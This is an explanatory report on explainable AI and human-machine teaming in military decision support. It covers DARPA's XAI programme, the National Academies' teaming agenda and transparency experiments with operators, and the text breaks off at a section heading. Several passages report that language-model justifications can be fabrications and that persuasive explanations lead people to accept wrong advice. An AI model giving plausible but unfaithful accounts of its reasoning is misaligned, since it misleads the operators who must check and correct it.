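# Explainable AI and human-machine teaming in defence: national agendas, operator needs and accountability

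## What military decision support, teaming and explanation mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in satellite and drone imagery, rank possible targets and draft plans. A person then decides what to do. Since 2017 defence ministries have funded research and written rules to help this person understand the software's advice. Two fields have grown around that aim. Explainable AI develops methods for showing why a system produced an output, and human-machine teaming studies how people and AI systems can share a task. Ministries, engineers and lawyers use these terms loosely, so a single example helps to define them.

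*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a scenario in which an officer is guarding a military camp. An aircraft films several square kilometres around the camp, and software detects anything that moves. It alerts the officer to a vehicle driving fast to the south and a group of people approaching the inner perimeter from the east. The software gives similar scores to two readings of the group's behaviour, playing and running, and a lower but still appreciable score to digging. Then the vehicle turns onto the road that leads straight to the camp, and the officer has minutes at most to respond. Ground cameras show children in the east and armed people on a truck in the south. The software recommends asking the local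 police to escort the children away, and stronger countermeasures against the truck. The officer can accept a recommendation, reject it or wait for more information. The scenario is hypothetical, and HENSOLDT, which helped to write it, sells such equipment, so all the technology in it works as intended.

### Decision support and teaming

The camp software is a decision support system, which gives a person information, options or recommendations while the person formally decides. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always yield the same answer, and anyone can read the formula. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, which makes them harder to understand. Some questions,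 such as "What will the enemy do?", also stay uncertain however good the software is, according to *AI for Military Decision Making* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps. They have a point, since an officer who presses "accept" for lack of time to do anything else has still formally made a decision. The officer also keeps the legal duty, however good or bad the help is. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the people who use a system must comply with the law of war, and the system cannot do so for them.

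Human-machine teaming is a more ambitious arrangement, in which people and AI systems share a task and adjust to each other. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, complain that armed forces apply the term to almost anything, including a drone operator whose software recognises targets in the video. They prefer a continuum from tool to teammate. They place Project Maven, an American programme for flagging objects in surveillance footage, somewhere between a tool and a collaborator, because the software does not take over or hand back work as the situation changes. By that test, the camp system is also closer to a tool. It alerts the guards automatically and can aim the cameras, but the division of labour never shifts. A human-factors expert whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed saw little use in holding machines to the standard of human teams. The choice of word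 matters mainly when "team" suggests that the software understands the mission as a colleague would.

What mutual adjustment might involve is easier to see in a simulation by Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*. They let the authority delegated to the AI change over time by a simple rule:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

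Shared awareness here means how closely the operator's understanding of the situation matches the software's representation of it. The weights are for a hypothetical operation and are not based on real measurements. The simulation still showed a weakness in the idea, because under high uncertainty trust collapsed faster than the oversight rules could reduce the AI's authority.

### Transparency, traceability and trust

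Transparency is what a system shows its operator about its goals, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. The scores on the camp officer's screen are part of it. Explainable AI (XAI) is narrower and covers methods that show people why an AI system produced a given output. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that DARPA, the American defence research agency that ran an early XAI programme, wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners.

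Traceability serves people who need to reconstruct a decision afterwards, such as investigators, rather than the operator making it. It consists of records of data, model versions, outputs and human actions. The camp software logs each click by which the officer confirms having seen an update. An investigator could use the log to establish that the officer pressed the button, and when, but not whether the officer took in the warning, which may be what matters after a wrong decision. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, aims to serve both operator and investigator by requiring every recommendation to carry a justification that leads back to the data sources, so that the operator can accept or reject it.

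All this is meant to produce calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Some people trust a system too little and make too little use of it, while others trust it too much and give up control without noticing. Experiments have documented one form of excessive trust, called automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it or miss what it fails to report. The camp officer would show this bias by sending armed guards towards the "running" group without looking at the camera picture, or by never checking the north side because no alert came from there.

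### Why neural networks are opaque

Image recognition of this kind usually runs on neural networks. A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. Its first layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the results through a simple function. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label. A large network has millions of weights or more, and engineers don't set them by hand. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

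That procedure does not require any number inside the network to represent a gun barrel or a harpoon. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the root of the problem to standard training, which optimises prediction and creates no interface from which a person could read the reasons. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why the network labelled a vehicle a tank.

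The real reason for a model's output can be very different from the expected one. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main benchmark for automatic target recognition for more than 25 years, and networks now score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to ground clutter that the training and test images share.

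That experiment proves that the background is informative, but not that an ordinary network depends on it. Shaya's second test comes closer to proving dependence. On a newer set of images of civilian vehicles, a network that scored 96.8% in the scenes it was trained on scored only 22.8% in new scenes. A network that received only the vehicle, with the background hidden, scored 30.8% in the new scenes. The background had been misleading the first network, and its score in familiar scenes did not show this.

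### The main forms of explanation

The best-known way to explain an image classifier's output is a heatmap, which colours the regions of the image that most affected the score. One method, RISE, makes heatmaps without access to the network's internal workings, by repeatedly hiding random parts of the image and recording how the score changes. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB tried it on a photograph of a whaling ship, as a submarine officer might see it through a periscope. The heatmap highlighted the harpoon for the military label and the rigging for the civilian label. An officer who zooms in and recognises a whaling harpoon can tell that the ship is civilian.

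However, they chose that photograph for the purpose, and *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) summarises tests with less favourable results. Some popular heatmap methods behaved more like edge detectors than like reports of what the network had learned. In other tests, changes to the image too small to see altered the explanation but not the output. Such heatmaps lack faithfulness, which means that an explanation describes what produced the output and does not merely sound plausible.

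When a model's input is a list of measurements, or features, an explanation can give each one a weight. SHAP, a method based on game theory, takes the difference between the model's present output and its average output and divides it among the features. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) applies SHAP to the search for malicious circuits hidden in chips, where the explanation for a suspect component might read that one feature "contributed +0.12" to the probability. In an invented example for the truck at the camp, the average threat score is 0.20, speed adds 0.30, heading adds 0.25 and distance subtracts 0.05, giving a score of 0.70. The officer learns that speed counted most, but still has to judge why speed should count and whether this driver is hostile.

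An analyst may get more from similar past cases, since comparing pictures requires no knowledge of neural networks. *SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) retrieves the labelled images of known vehicles that are most similar to each new radar image. The closest match showed the right type of vehicle 77.7% of the time, and at least one of the closest five did so 93.5% of the time. But the labelled images came from MSTAR, so given Shaya's result, it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from the vehicle and how much from the field around it.

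Counterfactual explanations state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives the general form as "if X had not occurred, Y would not have occurred." In the camp example, the software would have kept the threat level low if the truck had stayed on its first road. Planning staffs already argue this way when someone asks why a plan does not take the northern route. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that answers such "why not" questions in a strategy game by working out which conditions, such as the number of friendly units, would have to change to produce the other action. For agents that learn by trial and error, researchers have applied the technique only in simplified game environments, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions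 in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026).

A confidence score can show an operator where to look, though it gives no reason for the label. For the whaling ship, the classifier gave 28% to "training ship", a rather civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat". A gap that narrow is a cue to zoom in. The scores are useful only if they match actual accuracy, so that labels scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which information about uncertainty improved people's decisions over a bare prediction, and another in which an explanation did not.

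Language models can also give reasons in full sentences. Nordic Defence Sector's *AI can support military planning* reports that the Swedish defence research agency FOI has adapted one for tactical planning under time pressure and tested it with 71 participants. A staff officer using such a tool might read that a plan crosses the river at the eastern bridge because enemy artillery covers the western one. The model generates this sentence by the same process as the plan, so the sentence may not describe how the plan came about. CSET warns that such justifications can be fabrications.

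### What explanation is for

FOI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report on military uses of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), names four purposes of explanation, including these three. The first is to give operators a correct mental model, meaning a sound working idea of what the system does and where it fails. The submarine officer, for instance, should know that the classifier may never have been trained on a whaler. The second is to give specialists insight into the system's tactics, as when a program that learned in a simulator wins dogfights with a manoeuvre that nobody taught it. The third is compliance with national and international law, which requires that someone can check the system's behaviour against the rules.

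The fourth purpose is to find faults, if possible before the system enters service. In another MSTAR example, a heatmap study that Shaya cites found that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on background clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. FOI judged that the techniques available at the time were useful mainly to developers looking for such faults, and left open whether they helped with the other three purposes.

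That judgement is less surprising given how differently the two people work. A developer has weeks to compare thousands of heatmaps and can discard the misleading ones, while the officer at the camp has a single heatmap and little time to assess it because a truck is already on the road.

### How a good explanation can lower accuracy

Simple arithmetic shows what is at stake for the officer. Let p be the share of advice that is right, f the share of right advice that the person wrongly rejects, and c the share of wrong advice that the person catches and corrects. Then

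team accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

In an illustrative case, the system's advice is right 90% of the time (p = 0.90), and the person rejects 2% of the right advice (f = 0.02) and corrects half of the wrong advice (c = 0.50). The team is then right in about 93% of cases (0.882 + 0.05), compared with 90% if the person accepted everything. If an explanation were so persuasive that the person caught only one wrong recommendation in ten (c = 0.10), the team would be right in about 89% of cases, which is worse than accepting all the advice without reading it.

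The person adds accuracy only if (1 − p)c exceeds pf, which in this example means catching more than 18% of the machine's errors. The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves. At p = 0.99, a person who wrongly rejects 2% of the correct advice lowers accuracy by 0.0198. Catching every machine error would add back only 0.01, so the person would still reduce accuracy overall.

The steep fall in c is an assumption, but experiments lend some support to the idea that c falls. Marusich and colleagues, whose lead author works at the US Army's research laboratory, asked 320 people online to judge, for example, whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation the model had written. The explanations made people follow both correct and incorrect predictions more often, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. The participants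 were not soldiers and did not face an approaching vehicle.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured the acceptance of right advice and the correction of wrong advice separately, as the formula does. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong advice more often, but their decisions still became more accurate. This is possible because, in the formula, when three in four recommendations are right, a drop in f raises accuracy three times as much as an equal drop in c lowers it. Explanations therefore reduce accuracy only if c falls more than three times as far as f.

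The formula gives every error equal weight, which no commander would do. Mistaking a warship for a whaler can lead to the loss of a submarine, while the reverse error can kill a fishing crew. A navy might reasonably accept a lower overall score from officers who reliably catch cases where a whaler has been mistaken for a warship.

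## The first American research agendas on explanation and teaming

When DARPA began to fund research on explanation, it focused more on military users than on developers. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that started the programme, gives two examples of people who need explanations to decide when to trust a model they did not build. One is an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity for further investigation. The other is an operator who tests a new autonomous system and must work out how to use it on future missions.

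DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams from universities and companies built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. DARPA thought the difficulty of explaining AI systems' conclusions was partly a result of AI's success. Early AI programs applied explicit rules and could print the steps behind a conclusion, but they were expensive to build and failed in situations that did not fit the rules. The machine-learning models that replaced them worked better but could not print such steps.

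DARPA assumed a trade-off in which the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, and it wanted techniques covering the range between the most accurate and the most explainable. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrated the trade-off with a "notional" graph. The graph puts neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other, and plots no measurements.

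### Two problems and three techniques

Each team worked on one or both of two problems. In data analysis, a model classifies events in video, images and text, and the analyst decides which results to pursue. Many are false alarms, and the analyst also has to notice if the model becomes less accurate, as it can when the world changes. In autonomy, a program learns by trial and error how to act in a simulator, for instance how to fly a drone. The operator reviews what it did and decides which tasks to give it next. The operator needs more from an explanation than the analyst does, because the analyst can usually look at the image again before deciding, while the operator has to predict how the program will behave in conditions that nobody has tested.

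Deep explanation, one of three kinds of technique DARPA suggested, changes a neural network or adds to it so that some of its internal parts correspond to things a person can name. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then answer that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.

Interpretable models learn a structure that a person can follow from the start, avoiding opaque neural networks as far as possible. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, are a familiar example. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas extended a family of interpretable models to recognise activities in video, including cooking scenes.

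In model induction, researchers experiment on a model from the outside without changing it. Charles River Analytics systematically added and removed concepts that people understand, recorded how a pedestrian detector's output changed, and built a second, causal model from the results. The method suits software that an armed force has bought but cannot inspect. But the second model only approximates the first, and may be wrong in the unusual cases where an operator needs it.

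DARPA was fairly relaxed about that weakness. In its call, it even welcomed techniques that would "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, though such rationalizations are close to the opposite of faithful explanations.

### How the teams measured a good explanation

The twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), described how an explanation is supposed to work. It improves a person's mental model of the system, which lets them predict when the system will fail. They then rely on the system at the right times, and the two perform better together. DARPA originally asked for a computational model that could predict how well a given explanation would work, but by 2019 the programme's schedule listed a theoretical model instead.

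Evaluators could measure every link in IHMC's chain. They could score the explanation against quality criteria, ask users how satisfied they were, test whether users could predict the system's behaviour, record performance on the task, and check whether users trusted the system when they should. A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on another, since a user may like an explanation and learn nothing from it. The list had no separate measure of faithfulness, and a user's rating of an explanation's accuracy can't replace one because the user does not know what happened inside the network.

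The evaluation plan had four conditions. People would use the explainable system with all of its explanations, some of them, or none, and another group would use a standard system that produced no explanations. The comparison with the standard system matters because making a model explainable might make it less accurate. Researchers who only switched explanations on and off could find a benefit but miss a larger loss from reduced accuracy.

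### What the user studies found

Gunning and Aha reported that SRI International's explanations, which pointed to the evidence in an image, substantially improved people's performance in initial studies. A team at Rutgers University explained a model by choosing the few training examples that best conveyed what it had learned. In early results, these examples helped people judge when to trust the model's predictions on familiar kinds of images.

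The programme's managers, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, published a fuller account in a 2021 retrospective. About 12,700 people had taken part in the teams' user studies, roughly 1,900 guided by researchers and the other 10,800 working alone, for example on Amazon's crowdwork platform. Users generally preferred systems that gave explanations as well as answers. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases.

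One reason for that last result is that an explanation adds nothing when the advice is right and the person would have accepted it anyway. Yang, Folke and Shafto of the Rutgers team found another reason in *Mitigating Belief Projection in Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). Without help, people predicted that an image classifier would give the same label they would. This assumption works when the classifier is right about things that people also find easy, but fails when the classifier makes an error. Well-chosen examples made people less likely to assume this, and heatmaps helped them detect errors in familiar categories.

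The Rutgers result is harder to reconcile with the finding by Marusich and colleagues that a language model's explanations led people to follow its wrong predictions more often. But the Rutgers examples showed people how the classifier behaves, including where it goes wrong, whereas the language model's explanations gave reasons to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

### Oregon State's tank experiment

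One of the programme's experiments shows how an explanation can improve people's understanding and still hinder them. For *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) recruited 124 people with no training in AI to watch a program play a simple strategy game, in which it controlled a tank and repeatedly chose what to attack. Participants tried to predict its next choice, and the researchers scored their descriptions of how it made decisions.

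There were two kinds of explanation. One was a heatmap of the game. The other was a set of bars that split the program's expected score for each action into its sources. In symbols,

expected score of an action = expected score from source 1 + expected score from source 2 + …

In an invented example, the program might predict a gain of 60 points from damaging an enemy fort and a loss of 25 from return fire, for a total of 35. For attacking a weaker target, it might predict a gain of 20 points and no loss. The totals show only that the program ranks the fort higher, while the bars also show that it does so despite predicting damage to itself, which a commander would want to know before letting it control a real tank.

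The researchers divided participants into four groups, who saw the heatmap, the bars, both or neither. Only the group with both described the program significantly better than the group with neither. But that group also had a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations it predicted the program's next action worse than all the other groups. Someone studying a system before a mission might accept those drawbacks, but an officer with a truck on the road could be worse off with both displays than with neither.

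The way people work through an explanation can matter as much as its content. Researchers at Oregon State later adapted the after-action review, a military routine for going over what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. People who assessed an AI with this routine found more of its reasoning flaws than people who had the same explanations but not the routine, and more of the flaws they reported were real.

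Counting correct predictions can be a misleading test of how well people understand an AI. In a study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues instead used a measure called "loss in value", which is the difference between the AI's own valuations of the option it chose and the option the person predicted. Suppose the AI values three moves at 10, 9.8 and 2, and makes the first. Someone who predicted the second is wrong by 0.2, and someone who predicted the third is wrong by 8. An ordinary score marks both as wrong, although the person who predicted the second move may understand the system very well.

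Civilian research since then has also produced mixed results. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), from a research group at the University of Cagliari, reports that explanations listing important features did not improve the accuracy of people's decisions. Counterfactual explanations seemed harder to understand, but they increased reliance on the AI and reduced mental load when its predictions were correct. Calibrated trust also requires people to rely less on the AI when it is wrong, which is where DARPA's teams had found explanations most valuable.

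### The National Academies' agenda

DARPA had mostly studied one person working with one model. The Air Force Research Laboratory was interested in larger teams, in which staffs at several headquarters would work with many AI systems to coordinate forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. In 2021 the laboratory asked the US National Academies whether existing research could support the design of such teams. A committee of 11 experts had nine months to answer, and the National Academies published its report, *Human-AI Teaming*, in 2022.

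Pentagon policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but the committee started from decades of automation research showing that people supervise machines poorly. They get bored when the machine works, fall behind when it fails, and lose the skills they would need to take over. The committee judged that people and AI together would outperform either alone only if the people could understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its advice, and control it in time.

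The National Academies committee took a more modest view of explanation than DARPA did. It distinguished a display, which shows what a system is doing now, from an explanation, which usually covers why the system did something earlier. The committee drew in part on a model of transparency based on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. It expected people under time pressure to decide mainly from the display. Explanations would mostly help during planning or in a review after the mission, when people could build a better mental model for next time. Some researchers doubted that an overloaded operator could use even the display, and argued that all such learning should take place before or after the mission. The committee left the dispute open and made it a research objective.

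Software that keeps learning makes the problem worse, because a mental model that was correct in training may be out of date by the time of the mission. The committee wanted ways to tell people quickly what had changed. Military secrecy also complicates explanation, because a system may base a recommendation on intelligence that the officer receiving it is not cleared to see. A complete explanation would then be illegal, and a partial one might mislead. The committee wrote that nobody knew how withholding such reasons affects the people who use the advice.

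### Trust, bias and shared understanding

An explanation can increase people's trust in a system without justifying it. The committee used a psychological model in which trust grows through three routes. The first is emotional, as when an adviser makes a person feel safe. The second is resemblance, as when someone who talks like a pilot gets some of the trust that people give to pilots, regardless of what they say. Only the third depends on following the reasoning, and it takes the most time. A targeting system that phrases its advice in correct military jargon therefore gains credibility before anyone has checked its reasons. The committee also cited experiments in which people relied more on a system after receiving explanations that contained no meaningful new information.

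The National Academies conclude that, because of automation bias, humans "cannot be viewed as independent adjudicators of AI recommendations". Suppose that an officer working alone would recognise eight out of ten whalers. If software has already labelled them patrol boats, the same officer may recognise only five. In the formula for team accuracy, c, the share of wrong advice that a person corrects, therefore can't be taken from tests of the person working alone. Automation bias also weakens the common assurance that a human check will catch the machine's errors, since the advice has already influenced the person checking.

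The committee drew its account of shared understanding from research on human teams, whose members perform better when they have similar and accurate ideas of the task and of each other. In one experiment it reviewed, a computer program took one of three roles in controlling a remotely piloted aircraft and could communicate with its two human teammates in restricted English. The program lacked this shared understanding and did not anticipate what information its teammates would need, so they had to ask for it, which delayed work on the targets. Over time the people began to work the same way as the program, and coordination broke down across the whole team.

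The program's teammates could understand each message when it came, but they needed information about the mission at the right moment. Better explanations of the program's output would not have solved that problem.

### Fifty-seven objectives and fifteen years

The National Academies committee set 57 research objectives and sorted them into near-term (one to five years), mid-term (six to ten years) and long-term (eleven to fifteen years) work. The most accessible and basic needs came first, and more advanced goals came later. The committee declined to rank the objectives fully beyond that, because all were important.

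The committee also called its 57 objectives "fundamental prerequisites" for introducing AI safely into critical operations. Taken literally, this would mean waiting until about 2036, but the committee expected armed forces to adopt AI soon, at least for limited uses. Such a long list is also little help to an official who can fund only five projects. The US Navy later gathered 23 experts to produce a shorter list for its own needs, and they chose five priorities.

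The committee wrote before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use, and it listed machines' weak grasp of ordinary language among the obstacles to teamwork. Current models have largely removed that obstacle, but they have also made the committee's warning about trust based on resemblance more urgent, because a machine can now talk like a pilot on any subject.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

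Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, made the best-known objection to calling AI a teammate. He argued that the word implies more than designers can deliver and may deceive users. He preferred terms such as "supertool" or "active appliance", which make clear that the machine serves a person who remains in control.

The National Academies granted that these arguments have merit but kept the word. The committee pointed out that armed forces have long worked with dogs and sea mammals, so a member of a military team need not be human. A group is a team if its members have different roles and depend on each other to complete a task. Maps and guns are tools because a soldier relies on them but they do nothing in return. The committee admitted that current AI fell well short of being a good teammate, and wanted designers to use that standard as a goal. It also held that teammates need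 not be equals and that people should have authority over the AI.

Both sides want a person in charge, but they disagree about how the word "teammate" affects the people who hear it. The committee's reply is incomplete because it shows only that the word can be useful to researchers, who know the definition, whereas Shneiderman was worried about users, who mostly don't. The example of dogs does not resolve that concern, because handlers do not expect a dog to justify a plan in fluent English.

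The committee's own findings give some support to the objection. It advised designers against human-like features and warned that people tend to treat a machine as a person when it gives explanations, more so if it speaks as "I". Explanations could therefore give a system the authority of a colleague even if its manual described it as an appliance. The question was still open in 2025, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a collection of essays titled *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*

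### Later DARPA programmes

DARPA took up several of these questions in later programmes. Its Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme tried to give software some understanding of the people it works with. Teams of three searched for victims in a simulated disaster in the video game Minecraft. Software observed them and inferred what they knew and intended, and in later experiments it also offered advice. The National Academies cautioned that such software might learn to predict what people do without grasping what they believe, and wanted research on how far teamwork can go with prediction alone.

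DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with decisions on which experts disagree, such as whom to treat first after an attack with many casualties. These decisions have no agreed right answer, so people cannot judge how far to trust a system by counting its errors. DARPA wanted to know whether people would delegate such decisions to a system that shares their priorities. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes of a decision-maker, including fairness and how much weight they give to whether a patient deserves help. They found that instructions in the prompt could steer language models towards different attributes. This makes the idea technically plausible, but they tested the models' choices, not whether a medic would or should hand over the decision.

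Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams, announced in 2024, aims to reduce the cost of these experiments by replacing some human participants with simulated ones. The National Academies had asked for computer models of teams that designers could use before building anything. Language models can now simulate the human team members, and thousands of simulated missions cost less than one exercise with real staff officers. But the simulated officers are useful only if they get bored, overloaded and too trusting in the same situations as real ones, and researchers need experiments with real officers to check this.

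## What operators need to know about a machine's advice

Before DARPA's programme began, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory were working out what a display should show someone supervising robots and drones. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sorted this information into three levels. Level 1 is what the system is doing, including its goal, current state and proposed action. Level 2 is the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints the system took into account. Level 3 is the system's forecast of what will happen, with the chance of success and the uncertainty.

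The levels follow a theory by the American engineer Mica Endsley, in which people become aware of a situation by noticing things, then understanding them, then predicting what comes next. Each step in the theory builds on the one before, but a display can show one level without the others. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected result, which would suit the officer at the camp with a truck on the road. But Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, noted that nobody had tested the suggestion.

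### One drone route at three levels

Suppose an operator has several drones and needs pictures of a bridge. The software recommends sending drone 2 up a northern valley, although drone 1 is closer. At level 1, the operator sees the goal, the route on a map, and drone 2's position, speed and fuel. At level 2, the display adds that drone 1 has no infrared camera and that the shorter southern route passes an air-defence battery. At level 3, it adds that drone 2 should arrive in 14 minutes and has an 80% chance of getting usable pictures. The drone should return with 20% of its fuel, above the 15% at which orders require refuelling. The display also shows that this fuel forecast relies on a three-hour-old weather report.

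The example is invented, but Chen and colleagues proposed displaying all these kinds of information. Each kind lets the operator catch a different mistake. If the commander has just switched the mission from the bridge to a ford, the stated goal is out of date. If the battery moved yesterday, the reason for avoiding the south no longer holds. If the wind has risen since the weather report, drone 2 may not get back. An operator who saw only a line on the map would have to think of these problems without a prompt.

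Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to increase trust, since a display that reveals a poor system should make people trust it less. They also listed an outcome in which the operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. Most of the experiments below could not detect this because they offered only two plans, so rejecting the wrong one meant choosing the right one. Operators in the field have more ways to be wrong, so they probably correct a smaller share of machine errors than people do in the laboratory.

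### The first tests

The best-known test of the model is also the most favourable to it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For every mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second as a fallback. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of each eight.

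According to figures in Bhaskara's review, participants accepted 76% of the right recommendations and rejected 55% of the wrong ones when the display showed only the basic plan. When it added reasons, they accepted 87% and rejected 67%. When it also added forecasts and their uncertainty, they accepted 89% and rejected 81%. If 62.5% of recommendations are right (p = 0.625), the formula for team accuracy gives 68% with the basic plan and 86% with the fullest display. Accepting every recommendation would give 62.5%. Neither workload nor response time increased.

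Displaying information about uncertainty helped participants most in rejecting wrong advice, as an armed force would hope. But Mercado and colleagues made the software err by leaving out information, such as a change in the commander's intent, that participants had received in separate messages. The display helped participants see that the software had ignored something they already knew. Such errors do happen in war, where a commander's wishes can change faster than anyone updates the software, but they are much easier to find than mistakes in the software's own reasoning.

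Participants also trusted the software more as the display showed more information, although the software's reliability stayed the same. Chen does not consider greater trust an achievement in itself. The better evidence of calibrated trust is that participants rejected more bad plans.

A replication by Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that performance was again best when the display showed everything, but this time people took longer to decide. They also rated the display with uncertainty as the least usable, although Bhaskara cautions that the early report of the experiment did not say whether the differences were statistically significant.

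In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while software recommended changes of route. Some saw only the recommendation, others also saw a reason such as "Dense Fog", and a third group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. Giving only the reason led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations, but adding the report's age cancelled that improvement.

That result raises doubts about the drone display above, because the age of a weather report is the kind of information Chen and colleagues wanted operators to have. Operators probably cannot tell from "1 hour" whether the fog has lifted. A more useful display might show that the fog usually clears by this time of day, or include an option to send a drone to look.

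In Wright's second experiment, participants had information about both routes from the start. Giving them the machine's reasons then had no clear benefit, and it hurt the performance of people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency. Explanations seem to help most when operators have little other information, but those operators are also the least able to check them.

### What the Australian experiments found

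Researchers at the University of Western Australia, working with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, have since run a long series of experiments on a similar task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a typical one. On each mission, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. They compared travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, weighted each factor as instructed, and allowed for conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one with bar charts showing how the software had calculated each score.

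With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the right advice, reached correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. They did not reject more of the wrong advice. The same pattern appears in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a 2023 experiment. Transparency raised acceptance of right advice from 88% to 94% but had no overall effect on the rejection of wrong advice.

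Researchers who report such results often say that transparency made people both more accurate and more biased towards agreeing. This sounds contradictory, but two standard measures from signal detection theory show how it can happen:

sensitivity = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

bias towards agreeing = ½ × [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose people go from accepting 88% of right advice to accepting 94%, but still accept 30% of wrong advice. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, rises from 1.70 to 2.08, and their bias towards agreeing rises from 0.33 to 0.52. They make fewer mistakes overall because they reject less right advice, but they catch no more of the machine's mistakes.

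That is a clear improvement for choosing a supply drone. It is much less reassuring for a targeting system, because the main reason for putting a person in charge of one is to catch errors.

The type of error may explain why transparency helped people reject wrong advice in Mercado's experiment but not in these. The Australian software made its own mistakes, such as overlooking rain or adding the wrong number to a score. Participants could use the bar charts to spot these mistakes, but only if they compared the bars with the map before time ran out. Mercado's participants only had to remember a message. Nobody has directly compared the two kinds of error, so this explanation is a guess.

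Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, more transparent displays helped people accept right advice and decide faster, lowered their workload and increased their trust. The displays did not help people reject wrong advice, and they made people more inclined to agree with the machine. All four earlier experiments in the pool had found that transparency improved sensitivity, so the pool apparently leaves out two less favourable 2021 experiments involving some of the same researchers, and the true average may be somewhat worse.

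In one of those studies, by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice. In the other, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could pay a small amount to check the software's advice with a calculator. Those with the more transparent display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time, and in a routine job it is. In a strike, it would mean that people had relied on the machine's explanation of itself instead of doing their own check. Participants checked more, and rejected more wrong advice, when a mistake would cost them more.

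### Confidence scores and explanations on request

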